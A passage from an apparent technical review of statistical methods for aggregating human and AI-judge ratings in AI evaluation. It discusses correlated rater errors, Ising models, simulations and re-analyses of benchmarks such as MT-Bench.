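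Selecting items on which two raters disagree can also make an outside judge look misleadingly good, because it guarantees that those two will agree poorly without constraining the outsider's ratings. On contested code summaries, GPT-4 Turbo led the human baseline by 0.43 when judging whether the content was adequate. He et al. then put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other two raters to determine which items were contested. The human in the judge's place led the other two by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python code, while GPT-4 Turbo, scored the same way, led by 0.26 and 0.30.

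Across all items, the matched human baseline scored higher than the best judge from the original studies in every comparison. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement. An evaluator who replaced the median with a posterior would still have to make these corrections, because the posterior also comes from the panel's own votes.

### Facts, taste and minority views

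A single true level suits questions whose answers can be looked up. If a summary gives the wrong dose of a drug, it is wrong even if 60 per cent of raters miss the error. The confusion matrices give more weight to the raters who catch such errors, as an evaluator would want. Whether a joke is funny or a remark offensive is often not something that can be looked up, and the evaluator may want to know what share of people object. Vote share or plausibilities suit that purpose better.

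Some questions fall between the two. A patient has one actual skin condition, but a photograph may not show enough to identify it, so experts could disagree about the photograph indefinitely.

Repeat ratings can help distinguish error from opinion, because a careless rater who sees the same item again will often change the answer, while a rater with a settled view will repeat it. In Dawid and Skene's data, one anaesthetist graded every form three times, but their model treats such repeats as further independent evidence about the patient and does not use them to distinguish error from opinion.

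Choosing the wrong model discounts the judgments of minorities. Suppose ten people check 1,000 responses for offensive content. Seven share one standard and three share another. All ten find 100 of the responses offensive, only the three object to another 200, and nobody objects to the remaining 700. A Dawid–Skene fit that starts from majority labels will treat the 200 disputed responses as harmless and give the three raters a false-alarm rate of 22 per cent (200 of 900). Those 200 responses then get almost full credit for being inoffensive, like the 700 that nobody objected to, whereas vote share would give them 0.7.

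Suppose instead that the evaluator had recruited seven people with the stricter standard and three with the other. The fitted model would classify the 200 responses as offensive and the three more tolerant raters' votes as errors. The responses' credit would fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0, although neither the responses nor anybody's opinion had changed. Vote share would fall too, but only from 0.7 to 0.3. In this example, the true level the model infers is set by the standard of the larger group of raters.

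Bonagiri and colleagues warn that with too little data or unsuitable assumptions, models like theirs could obscure genuine minority perspectives or overcorrect for differences between raters. This could happen with ConvAbuse, one of their datasets, in which eight raters judged how abusive conversations with two chatbots were. The raters' estimated accuracies ranged from 52 to 80 per cent, but these estimates alone cannot show whether the lowest-scoring rater was careless or had a different idea of abuse.

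If evaluators know which group each rater belongs to, they can fit the model separately to each group and publish both sets of scores. The model then compares careless raters only with people who share their standard, so its confusion matrices correct for carelessness without hiding the disagreement between the groups.

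## Theory and tests: raters who share the same errors

Raters with the same background or training may share mistakes as well as standards. The Dawid–Skene model does not allow for shared mistakes because it assumes conditional independence, meaning that once an item's true level is known, one rater's label provides no further information about another's. Under this assumption, raters can still agree often, but only because they are responding to the same true level. The E-step relies on the assumption when it multiplies the raters' probabilities together. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that correlated biases, shared training or social influence could violate it, and they leave dependence between raters to future work.

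### Three copies of one vote

Suppose three raters are each 80 per cent accurate and half of all responses are correct. If their errors are independent, three votes for "correct" give a posterior of 0.985. If two of the raters copy the third, their votes add no information, and the posterior should be 0.8.

This calculation assumes the accuracies are known. Estimating them increases the error, because the model infers accuracy from agreement and so treats raters who always agree as perfect. Suppose A and B always agree, C rates independently of them, and all three are 80 per cent accurate. C then agrees with A and B on 68 per cent of the responses, and the earlier agreement formula gives A and B an accuracy of 100 per cent and C an accuracy of 68 per cent. When A and B say "correct" and C says "incorrect", the fitted posterior without smoothing is 1. It should be 0.5, because A and B amount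 to a single source that is only as accurate as C.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they compare laboratory tests without a definitive diagnosis. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* warns that positively correlated errors would make its estimates of the tests' accuracy too high, although it found no convincing sign of such errors in its own data.

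Raters can also share errors without copying. Suppose 10 per cent of responses contain a misleading detail that fools every rater, and on the rest each rater is independently right eight times in nine. Each rater's overall accuracy is still 80 per cent. If every rater votes "correct", the posteriors are:

| Raters, all voting "correct" | Independent model | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.86 |
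| 7 | 0.9999 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.999999999 | 0.61 |

The correct posterior probability that a unanimous panel is right falls as the panel grows. This is because at least one rater in a large panel usually errs on an ordinary response, whereas misleading responses always produce unanimity. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that if a shared bias persists, an evaluator who treats judgments as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

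AI judges also share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families on whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02 per cent. Some of these "errors" may be on items that people disagreed about.

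### Why the credit suffers more than the label

A hard label is correct as long as the right level has the highest posterior probability. Posterior expected credit also requires the posterior to be calibrated, because the credit is computed from the probabilities.

When three raters always agree that an output is correct, the hard label is "correct" whether the posterior is 0.8 or 0.985. That label is right 80 per cent of the time, so its expected squared error is 0.20. A credit of 0.8 would reduce the error to 0.16, but the overconfident credit of 0.985 reduces it only to 0.194, so most of the benefit of averaging is lost.

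The ranking of systems doesn't change in this example, because each rule has only two possible credits and both rules give the higher one to the same responses. Overconfidence brings some scores closer to the truth by offsetting part of the pull from the pooled prior. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.73 with the overconfident credits and 0.64 with the calibrated ones.

A shared bias that favours one system can distort rankings. Suppose X is right 70 per cent of the time and Y 75 per cent. X writes long answers, and all the raters accept the same third of its incorrect ones because of their length. If the raters make no other mistakes, X scores 0.80 and Y 0.75. Every subset of raters gives the same wrong order, so ranking stability is 1. Majority vote and vote share also give the wrong order.

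### An Ising model of the votes

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop the independence assumption. They use an Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet align. For two levels, 0 and 1, the probability of a set of votes J is

$$P(J\mid Y=y)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)}J_j+\sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(y)}J_jJ_k\Big)$$

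Y is the true level, and $J_j$ is 1 if judge j votes for level 1 and 0 otherwise. The number $h_j$ sets how readily judge j votes for level 1. A positive coupling $W_{jk}$ makes judges j and k more likely to both vote for level 1, and a negative one makes this less likely. Setting all couplings to zero restores independence. If the couplings are the same at both levels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that account for the dependence. If they differ, the way pairs of judges vote together is also evidence about Y.

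In one example by Balasubramanian and colleagues, judges 1 and 3 have similar training and prompts and tend to vote together, while judge 2 tends to differ from both. On one item, judge 1 votes for level 0 and the other two vote for level 1. With an even prior, the Ising model gives level 1 a posterior probability of 0.038. The independent model, given each judge's true error rates, gives it 0.968. The independent model does not account for how rarely judges 2 and 3 vote for level 1 together, especially when level 1 is the true level.

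The example proves that a confident reversal is possible, but the panel is unusual. Judges 1 and 3 vote against the truth most of the time, and this pattern of votes would occur on only about one item in 400. Over all eight possible patterns, the Ising model is right about the level 86 per cent of the time and the independent model 84 per cent.

### What the theorems prove

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding judges may not correct the independent model's errors. Their two main theorems assume that every pair of judges has the same coupling, weak at level 0 and strong at level 1, that both models use the exact values of the relevant probabilities, and that the number of judges grows without limit.

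In Theorem 1, each judge votes for level 1 half the time, whatever the true level. At level 0 the panel splits about evenly, while at level 1 most judges vote the same way, though which way is random. The size of the majority therefore identifies the level, and the best rule's error rate falls to zero. The independent model treats each vote separately, and a single vote carries no information about the level, so the model always picks the level that was more likely before the votes.

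In Theorem 2, each judge is better than chance. At level 1, the panel now usually leans heavily toward the right answer, but sometimes toward the wrong one. If π is the share of items at level 1 and p is the probability that the panel leans the right way on them, the independent model's error rate approaches π(1 − p), while the best rule's again falls to zero. The formula gives an error rate of just under 4 per cent for one setting that Balasubramanian and colleagues simulate.

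The theorem also requires wrong-way majorities to be more lopsided than the usual vote at level 0. In that setting, about 16 per cent of judges vote for level 1 when the true level is 0, but only 2 per cent do in a wrong-way majority, where the true level is 1. The best rule therefore treats near-unanimity for level 0 as evidence for level 1. A panel of seven could not reliably tell 2 per cent from 16 per cent, so the theorem has little bearing on panels of ordinary size.

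Theorem 3 is more relevant to posterior expected credit. It adds a hidden factor, such as an item's difficulty, that shifts all the judges' votes together. As the panel grows, a posterior that treats the votes as independent goes to 0 or 1, but the correct posterior settles between them, because even unlimited votes cannot fully separate the true level from the hidden factor.

In one special case of their formula, the correct posterior approaches the vote share as the panel grows. This happens if the levels are equally common and the log-odds of a vote for "correct" average 0.5 for correct responses and −0.5 for incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1 from item to item. For a large panel that splits 60 to 40, the correct posterior is then about 0.6. With 100 raters who are about 60 per cent accurate on average, the independent model gives more than 0.999 for the same split. Both models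 choose the same hard label, so the error affects only the credit.

### Tests with six AI judges

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their models on votes from six AI judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was accurate. All the methods estimated their parameters without an answer key. The table shows the percentage of test items each method labelled correctly, averaged over 20 trials.

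| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, independent model | Ising, same couplings at both levels | Ising, different couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80 | 82 | 88 | 90 |
| Toxicity | 69 | 72 | 77 | 79 |
| Summarization | 60 | 61 | 64 | 68 |

Weighting the judges adds one to three percentage points to majority vote. Modelling the dependence as well, with different couplings at each level, adds another seven or eight. These are large gains, but Balasubramanian and colleagues tuned any adjustable settings by hand for best performance, which may have favoured the more flexible models. The toxicity key was itself a majority vote among human raters, and for half of the comments, between a quarter and three quarters of the raters had said "toxic". The results measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the posteriors were calibrated well enough to use as credits.

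Kohli is more pessimistic about sophisticated aggregation, concluding that no weighting scheme can make up for correlated errors among judges. On the sentence task, the Dawid–Skene model got 70.7 per cent right and majority vote got 72.0. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires an answer key, got only 72.2, whereas simulated judges with independent errors reached about 94. Weights based on the correlations between judges were unstable, helping on one dataset and doing worse than majority vote on another. However, Kohli did not test an Ising model with different couplings at each level, which can use information that no weighted vote can.

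### Do human raters share errors?

These tests used AI judges, and people may be less alike. Kohli summarises a panel of k judges by its effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39 for the nine AI judges on the main task, which makes them together worth 2.2 independent votes. Ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three datasets, which implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16.

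Kohli drew the human labels at random from each item's pool of 100, without tracking who gave them. The estimate therefore reflects errors people share because an item is hard or ambiguous, and it cannot identify particular people who make the same mistakes. These shared errors still break conditional independence, because when one rater gets an item wrong, another is more likely to get it wrong too.

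In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared people and image classifiers on 4,800 images, many blurred by noise. They estimated the correlation between two raters' underlying confidence in each label, given the true label. The correlation was about 0.7 for two people, 0.65 to 0.75 for two classifiers, and 0.4 for a person and a classifier. These figures are not comparable with Kohli's because they describe unobserved confidence rather than right and wrong answers, but they suggest that people can be as dependent on one another as machines are. Neither study compared raters who shared guidelines, training or background with raters who did not, so how much those causes contribute remains unclear.

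### Remedies and what they need

An evaluator can model the dependence, but a full Ising model needs a coupling for every pair of raters. For six judges and two levels, that means 43 parameters instead of 13. For the 65 raters in MT-Bench, the model would need 2,080 couplings per level, but the average pair rated only about ten responses in common.

*Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) presents a model for large groups of raters who each label only some of the items. It divides the items at each true level into hidden groups and lets the raters' reliability vary between groups, so it can account for raters all doing badly on the same kind of item. Its average accuracy across 17 real datasets was higher than that of each of the 10 established methods it was compared with. *CARE* (2026) instead separates quality from shared influences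 on AI judges, such as a response's length or style.

More complex models also need more raters per item. Three raters are the minimum for fitting the two-level Dawid–Skene model, and they are too few to test its independence assumption. With four or more, an evaluator can add correlation terms and see whether the fit improves. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends that analysts specify in advance which medical tests are likely to depend on each other. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* finds that the form of dependence in the model affects the bias of the estimates.

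A simpler correction is to multiply the log-odds from the votes by $n_{\text{eff}}/k$. For three raters who always agree, this factor is one third, and the posterior drops from 0.985 to the correct 0.8. But this discounts every rater equally. If A and B copy each other and C disagrees, the posterior with known accuracies drops from 0.8 to 0.7, when it should be 0.5. Calculating $n_{\text{eff}}$ also requires an answer key for some of the items.

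Recruiting raters who are likely to make different mistakes can reduce shared errors at their source. The lower correlation that Steyvers and colleagues found between people and classifiers suggests mixing the two, provided that neither is much less accurate than the other. Yang and colleagues show that repeated checks of an existing label may fail to distinguish a correct label from a shared bias, and give conditions under which asking for a new label can. Their method requires the evaluator to specify the possible biases and how strongly each affects every kind of check.

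An evaluator can test any model's calibration by having experts determine the true labels for a sample of items. If the model is calibrated, one or two of every 100 responses with a posterior of 0.985 for "correct" should be incorrect. If the raters were copying one another, as in the opening example, about 20 would be incorrect.

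## Simulations with known answers

Simulated ratings, unlike real ones, let researchers check a system's score against its true quality, which they set before generating the ratings. Bonagiri and colleagues used simulated ratings to compare majority vote, the hard Dawid–Skene label and posterior expected credit.

### The design

The simulations have six systems and vary six features of the ratings:

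- the share of adversarial raters, whose labels tend to be wrong, from 0 to 40 per cent
- the share of strict raters, who mark too low, from 0 to 40 per cent
- the share of lenient raters, who mark too high, from 0 to 40 per cent
- the share of hard items, from 0 to 20 per cent
- the number of labels per item, from three to nine
- the gaps in quality between the systems, either narrow or wide

With wide gaps, the six systems have true qualities of 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.20. With narrow gaps, the qualities run from 0.75 down to 0.50 in steps of 0.05. A figure caption in the paper swaps these two lists. This is almost certainly an error, because all three rules made more ranking mistakes in the configuration labelled "tight".

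Score error is the average squared difference between a system's score and its true score. Bonagiri and colleagues discuss it as a measure of how well a rule recovers the true labels, but their figures must describe the system scores, which are what an evaluator publishes. The figures are too small to be errors on individual responses. The largest is 8.42 thousandths, whereas a rule that gave full credit to one incorrect response in 20 and was right about the rest would have a squared error per response of 0.05, or 50 thousandths.

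Two other measures, Kendall's tau-b and ranking accuracy, compare the estimated ranking with the true one. The paper does not define ranking accuracy, but its values match the share of pairs of systems that a rule puts in the right order. Without ties, tau-b is twice that share minus 1, so the two measures give the same information. Ranking stability does not use the true ranking.

### Errors in the scores

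The table shows the score error, in thousandths, for nine of the configurations.

| Configuration | Majority vote | Hard Dawid–Skene label | Posterior expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels per item | 4.78 | 3.59 | 5.71 |
| Five labels per item | 2.62 | 1.56 | 2.36 |
| Nine labels per item | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Narrow gaps | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| No hard items | 1.10 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
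| No adversarial raters | 2.02 | 1.38 | 2.05 |
| 40% adversarial raters | 8.42 | 3.47 | 5.54 |
| 40% strict raters | 3.65 | 1.69 | 2.60 |
| 40% lenient raters | 4.44 | 1.87 | 2.86 |

The hard label has the smallest error in each of the 24 rows of the full results. The credit's error is 37 to 67 per cent larger than the hard label's.

The credit has a smaller error than majority vote in 17 of the 24 rows, the same error in one and a larger error in six. Bonagiri and colleagues overstate this result when they write that the credit "consistently outperforms" majority vote. The three rows for five labels, wide gaps and 20 per cent hard items repeat the same configuration, as do the two rows for no adversarial raters and 20 per cent strict raters. If each configuration is counted once, the credit has the smaller error in 15 of 21, the same error in one and the larger error in five.

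Three of those five losses are less than 5 per cent. In the other two, one with three labels per item and the other with narrow gaps between systems, the credit's error is about 20 per cent larger than majority vote's. Both conditions are common in practice, since ratings are expensive and evaluators often compare systems of similar quality.

The credit's advantage over majority vote is greatest when many raters are bad. With 40 per cent adversarial raters, the typical error in a system's score (the square root of the score error) is about 0.09 for majority vote, 0.07 for the credit and 0.06 for the hard label. Both model-based rules can use an adversarial rater's answers. On a yes-or-no question, a rater who is wrong 80 per cent of the time is as informative as one who is right 80 per cent of the time, provided the model correctly identifies which is which.

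The simulations include at most 40 per cent adversarial raters. If most raters were adversarial, the majority labels used to start the EM algorithm would tend to be wrong, and the algorithm could converge to a solution with the levels swapped.

### Does the pooled prior explain the credit's larger error?

A likely explanation for the gap between the credit and the hard label is the pooled prior, which pulls every system's score towards the average. If s is the slope of the line relating scores to true success rates, and Var(p) is the variance of those rates across the systems, then

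$$\text{score error}\approx(1-s)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)+\text{noise}$$

With equally good raters and an even prior, the credit has a flatter slope than the hard label, so its first term is larger.

Some of the results fit this explanation. More raters make the slope steeper, so the credit's disadvantage should shrink as labels are added. The gap between the two errors does fall, from 2.12 thousandths with three labels per item to 0.26 with nine. The size of the errors is also plausible. If three raters were each 80 per cent accurate and the systems had the wide-gap qualities, the pull towards the average alone would give a score error of 6.5 thousandths for the credit and 2.6 for the hard label. The simulations with three labels gave 5.71 and 3.59.

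The effect of the gaps between systems fits less well. The variance of the true qualities is 7.6 times as large with wide gaps as with narrow ones, so the first term should grow by the same factor. But the credit's error exceeds the hard label's by 0.80 thousandths with wide gaps and 0.26 thousandths with narrow ones, only about three times as much. Something else probably contributes, perhaps mistakes in the estimated confusion matrices.

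Bonagiri and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could by rerunning the simulations with a separate prior for each system. If pooling is the cause, most of the credit's disadvantage should disappear.

### Errors in the rankings

Pulling all the scores towards the average does not change their order, so a rule can have a larger score error and still rank well. The table shows tau-b between the estimated and true rankings.

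| Configuration | Majority vote | Hard Dawid–Skene label | Posterior expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels per item | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.992 |
| Nine labels per item | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Narrow gaps | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.953 |
| 40% adversarial raters | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.996 |

Most of these differences are tiny. With narrow gaps, ranking accuracy is 96.9 per cent for majority vote and 97.6 per cent for both the hard label and the credit. With six systems, majority vote therefore puts about one pair in the wrong order in every two rankings, and the other rules about one pair in every three. With 40 per cent adversarial raters, the accuracies are 98.8 per cent for majority vote, 99.7 for the hard label and 99.8 for the credit.

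The spacing of the published tau-b figures fits 100 simulated datasets per configuration, or 1,500 pairs of systems. If so, majority vote got about 46 pairs wrong with narrow gaps and the credit about 35. That difference of 11 would be only 1.2 standard errors if the two rules had been tested on separate datasets. The rules were probably tested on the same datasets, which makes the comparison more precise, but the paper reports no paired test. The result with 40 per cent adversarial raters is more convincing, because majority vote got about 17 pairs wrong and the credit three.

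The ranking results are also the best evidence from these simulations that averaging over the posterior helps. Across the 21 distinct configurations, the credit's tau-b is higher than the hard label's in 11, equal in nine and lower in one. The average tau-b is 0.994 for the credit, 0.993 for the hard label and 0.991 for majority vote. The credit's advantage over the hard label is largest with three labels per item, where the posterior is most uncertain.

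Its lead does not extend to ranking stability, which is the main reason Bonagiri and colleagues give for using it:

| Labels per item | Majority vote | Hard Dawid–Skene label | Posterior expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| 7 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| 9 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.992 |

The hard label and the credit give the same results to three decimal places at every label count, so the small gain over majority vote must come from modelling the raters, which both rules do. The table therefore doesn't support the distinction Bonagiri and colleagues draw between the two rules, that the hard label is good at recovering labels and the credit is good at producing stable rankings.

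With nine labels per item, majority vote ranked the systems correctly every time and still had the lowest stability.

Bonagiri and colleagues report simulated stability only for these four label counts, not for narrow gaps or large numbers of adversarial raters, where rankings are more likely to change with the panel.

### The missing comparison with vote share

The simulations include only three of the four rules needed to separate the effect of modelling the raters from the effect of keeping the uncertainty.

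| | Keeps one label per item | Keeps the proportions or probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Counts all raters equally | Majority vote | Vote share (not tested) |
| Models each rater | Hard Dawid–Skene label | Posterior expected credit |

The simulations omit vote share, so they cannot show how much an evaluator would gain by simply averaging the raters' labels. Vote share is a common baseline in related work. In *Aggregating Soft Labels from Crowd Annotations Improves Uncertainty Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, Wright and Augenstein (2022) list it with Dawid–Skene posteriors among four widely used ways to turn several people's labels into probabilities. Bonagiri and colleagues cite their work. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes a "soft variant" of majority vote, which is vote share.

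Vote share would probably have had the largest score error of the four. With raters who are 80 per cent accurate, its slope is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. The slope doesn't depend on the number of raters, so with the wide-gap qualities the score error is about 10 thousandths whether each item has three labels or nine.

Vote share's rankings might still be competitive. For three such raters and systems near the middle of the scale, the squared slope divided by the variance is 2.51 for vote share, the same as for majority vote and slightly below the credit's 2.65. Adversarial raters would hurt vote share more than the credit.

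### When the simulator matches the model

A simulation tends to favour methods that share its assumptions. The *STABLEVAL* paper names a public code repository but does not specify how its simulator generates labels, how many raters and items it creates, or how often an adversarial rater gives a wrong label. If each strict, lenient or adversarial rater has a fixed confusion matrix and makes mistakes independently of the others, the labels on all but the hard items follow the Dawid–Skene model exactly.

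Hard items break the model's assumption that a rater's error rates are the same for every item. As their share rises from 0 to 20 per cent, all three rules get worse, and the two that rely on the model, the credit and the hard label, lose much of their advantage over majority vote. The credit's score error goes from 45 per cent below majority vote's to 10 per cent below. Majority vote's error is three times as large as the hard label's without hard items and 1.7 times as large with 20 per cent.

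Other simulations show large gains from modelling raters when the model is right. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) gave each simulated item three, five or seven independent votes and measured how often each method recovered the true label. The Dawid–Skene model beat majority vote by six to seven percentage points. Without adversarial raters, the gain was 3.0 to 3.5 points. It was 8.7 to 10.8 points when raters missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. Unlike a single accuracy figure, a confusion matrix can represent this difference in error rates.

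A simpler method in the same study weighted each rater by their agreement with the consensus. It barely improved on majority vote, and with three votes per item the two methods gave identical results. One probable reason is that each vote made up a third of the consensus used to judge it, and that consensus was wrong on a fifth of the items. Even adversarial raters therefore got nearly full weight.

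Balasubramanian and colleagues ran a similar simulation with six judges who made independent errors. Learned weights beat equal ones whenever the judges differed in quality. They call this a sanity check because the simulated judges satisfy the model's assumptions by design.

Changing the simulator can reverse the result. *Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation* (2023) simulated 1,000 people voting on 100 yes-or-no questions whose true answers were proportions, such as 60 per cent yes. The votes came from a modified Dawid–Skene model introduced in the paper, and that model estimated the proportions most accurately. The original model had extremely large errors because its posteriors were too close to 0 or 1. This simulation favours the modified model, just as a simulation with one true level per item favours the original.

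Quality might also vary continuously instead of falling into a few levels. Ahn proves that the accuracy of the Dawid–Skene model can then level off below the best achievable, however many items people rate. If quality does come in discrete levels, the model can be correct but needs more items than one that uses the order of the rating scale. For K levels, Dawid–Skene estimates K(K − 1) probabilities per rater, while the order-based model estimates K parameters (20 against 5 on a five-point scale).

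### Training a classifier on all the labels

The trade-off between using more information and relying on a model also arises in training a classifier on ratings. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026) compares training on every rater's label with training on one majority label per example. In its mathematical model, each example has m yes-or-no labels. All raters follow the same underlying rule but make random mistakes, more often on examples near the boundary between the two classes.

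Having more raters helps the two methods in different ways. The table shows how the variance of the estimated boundary's direction changes when the number of raters per example quadruples, assuming there are already many raters and the examples' features follow a bell curve.

| Assumed model of rater error | Training on all labels | Training on majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Falls to a quarter | Falls to half |
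| Wrong | Hardly changes | Falls to half |

A correct model learns faster from all the labels than from majority labels. Majority labels lose information because, when the number of raters $m$ is large, the majority is almost always right except on examples very close to the boundary. Only a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the examples are close enough to help locate the boundary.

If the model of rater error is wrong, adding raters does not remove the resulting error from the all-labels method, while majority labels keep improving at their slower rate. Cheng and colleagues conclude that aggregating labels can be sensible when the labelling process is hard to model.

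Training on majority labels also makes the classifier overconfident, and the problem gets worse as the number of raters grows.

These theorems are about classifiers, not rankings of AI systems, and the all-labels method does not use Dawid–Skene posteriors. But posterior expected credit has the same risk, because its advantage over simpler rules also depends on modelling the raters well. Cheng and colleagues also show that learning each rater's reliability can restore the faster rate, provided the estimates approach the true values as data accumulate.

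They tested the predictions on two sets of human labels. The first had 39 labels for each of 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird. Training on all the labels gave lower classification error and better calibration. The second was CIFAR10-H, the set of small photographs with about 50 labels each. On the full set, the two methods performed almost equally, because all raters agreed on more than 80 per cent of the images. On the 441 images with at most 90 per cent agreement, training on all the labels did better.

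A third experiment compared hard and soft Dawid–Skene labels. Cheng and colleagues used a neural network to generate labels of adjustable accuracy for the CIFAR-10 photographs, then trained classifiers on several versions of those labels. Hard Dawid–Skene labels gave a lower test error than majority labels, and soft labels, which keep the posterior probabilities, lowered it further. Training on all the raw labels gave the lowest error, but that method had the advantage of assuming the correct form for the model that had generated them.

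Keeping the probabilities therefore helped in training, but it made the system scores less accurate in the simulations by Bonagiri and colleagues. A classifier is trained on each example's probabilities together with the image, so an uncertain label influences it less. A system score is only an average of the credits, so any bias they share remains.

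## Re-analyses of human-rated benchmarks

Real ratings come without known true scores, so re-analyzing them can show how stable a ranking is but not whether it is right. Bonagiri and colleagues applied the same three rules to four published datasets.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Systems | Responses | Raters | Labels | Unanimous responses | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
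| MT-Bench | Which of two chatbot responses is better | 6 | 960 | 65 | 6,710 | 16.6% | 53.0% |
| ConvAbuse | How abusive a conversation with a chatbot is | 2 | 2,894 | 8 | 9,571 | 78.4% | 84.4% |
| QAGS | Whether an article supports a summary sentence | 2 | 953 | 169 | 2,859 | 65.6% | 77.1% |
| MSLR | The quality of a summary of medical studies | 6 | 39 | 2 | 78 | 69.2% | 69.2% |

Their formal definition of ranking stability uses tau-b, but for these datasets they report how much the ranks vary. They ranked the systems using random subsets of the raters, took the standard deviation of each system's rank, and averaged it over the systems. A value of 0 means no system ever changed rank.

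| Dataset | Majority vote | Hard Dawid–Skene label | Posterior expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

Posterior expected credit is the most stable rule on one dataset, ties on two and is the least stable on one. Bonagiri and colleagues mention 95 per cent intervals for their stability figures but print none, and they do not state how many raters each subset contained. They report ten repetitions per configuration for the stability analysis, which is few for separating figures as close as 0.197 and 0.223.

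### Datasets with two systems or two raters

ConvAbuse and QAGS each compare two systems. On ConvAbuse, the chatbot E.L.I.Z.A. has an expected credit of 0.193 and CarbonBot has 0.043. A higher score here means more abusive conversations, not a better chatbot. On QAGS, the two scores are 0.722 and 0.529. With gaps this wide and hundreds of responses per system, any reasonable rule would give a stable ranking.

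QAGS is also an odd comparison because its two systems summarised different articles. One summarised stories from CNN and the Daily Mail and the other summarised the XSUM collection, so the gap may come from the articles as much as from the systems.

MSLR has six systems but only 39 responses, between four and eight per system. Raters scored each summary on four facets, including fluency and how well it described the patients. Bonagiri and colleagues averaged the facet scores and sorted the averages into low, medium and high quality. Five of the six systems rank differently under posterior expected credit than under majority vote. One system, with five responses, rises from 0.700 under majority vote to 0.848 under the credit and moves from second place to first.

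Two raters are too few to identify the Dawid–Skene model, but the fitted model still gives confident estimates. The raters disagree on 12 of the 39 responses, yet the model puts at least 74 per cent of the probability on one level for each of those 12.

The credit's worse stability on MSLR is a smaller matter than 0.587 against 0.503 suggests. A subset of two raters presumably contains one of them, so each rule can produce only two rankings. The published figures fit this. The average distance between a system's best and worst rank is 1.167 places for the credit and 1.000 for the other rules, which is the same ratio as between the standard deviations. Added up over six systems, that is seven places instead of six. (Ten draws from two rankings could not give exactly 0.503, so the tables for real data may use more than ten repetitions.)

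### The result on MT-Bench

The case for posterior expected credit on real ratings therefore depends on MT-Bench. All six of its systems date from 2023, and all three rules rank them the same way.

| System | Majority vote | Hard Dawid–Skene label | Posterior expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.791 | 0.856 | 0.847 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.781 | 0.834 | 0.840 |
| Claude-v1 | 0.744 | 0.794 | 0.778 |
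| Vicuna-13B | 0.478 | 0.619 | 0.622 |
| Alpaca-13B | 0.150 | 0.284 | 0.290 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.084 | 0.113 | 0.131 |

Modelling the raters changes the scores a good deal, by up to 0.141. Averaging over the posterior then changes them by at most 0.018.

The averaging has so little effect because the fitted model leaves little uncertainty to average over. The mean ambiguity of an MT-Bench response (one minus its highest posterior probability) is 0.065, so on average the model gives the most probable level a probability of 93.5 per cent. That is remarkably high, given that the labels are unanimous for only one response in six and two labels for the same response match just over half the time.

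The stability gain is split more evenly. Of the 0.062 improvement over majority vote, 0.036 comes with the hard label and 0.026 with the averaging. On the other published measure, the distance between a system's best and worst rank, both model-based rules score 0.667 places and majority vote scores 1.000.

The difference of 0.026 between the hard label and the credit could easily be chance. If two neighbouring systems swap places in one of ten draws, each system's rank has a standard deviation of 0.30, and together they contribute 0.10 to the average over six systems. If they swap in two draws, each standard deviation is 0.40 and the contribution is 0.13. A single extra swap can therefore change the average by more than 0.026. Even with 50 draws, a pair that swaps a tenth of the time would give the average a standard error of about 0.02. As with the simulations, a paired test might be more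 precise, but the paper reports none.

Bonagiri and colleagues do not report which systems changed rank. Under majority vote, Claude-v1 is 0.037 behind GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-13B is 0.066 behind Alpaca-13B. Posterior expected credit widens these gaps to 0.062 and 0.159, which may be why fewer ranks changed, but GPT-4's lead in first place shrinks from 0.010 to 0.007.

### Votes on pairs turned into labels for single responses

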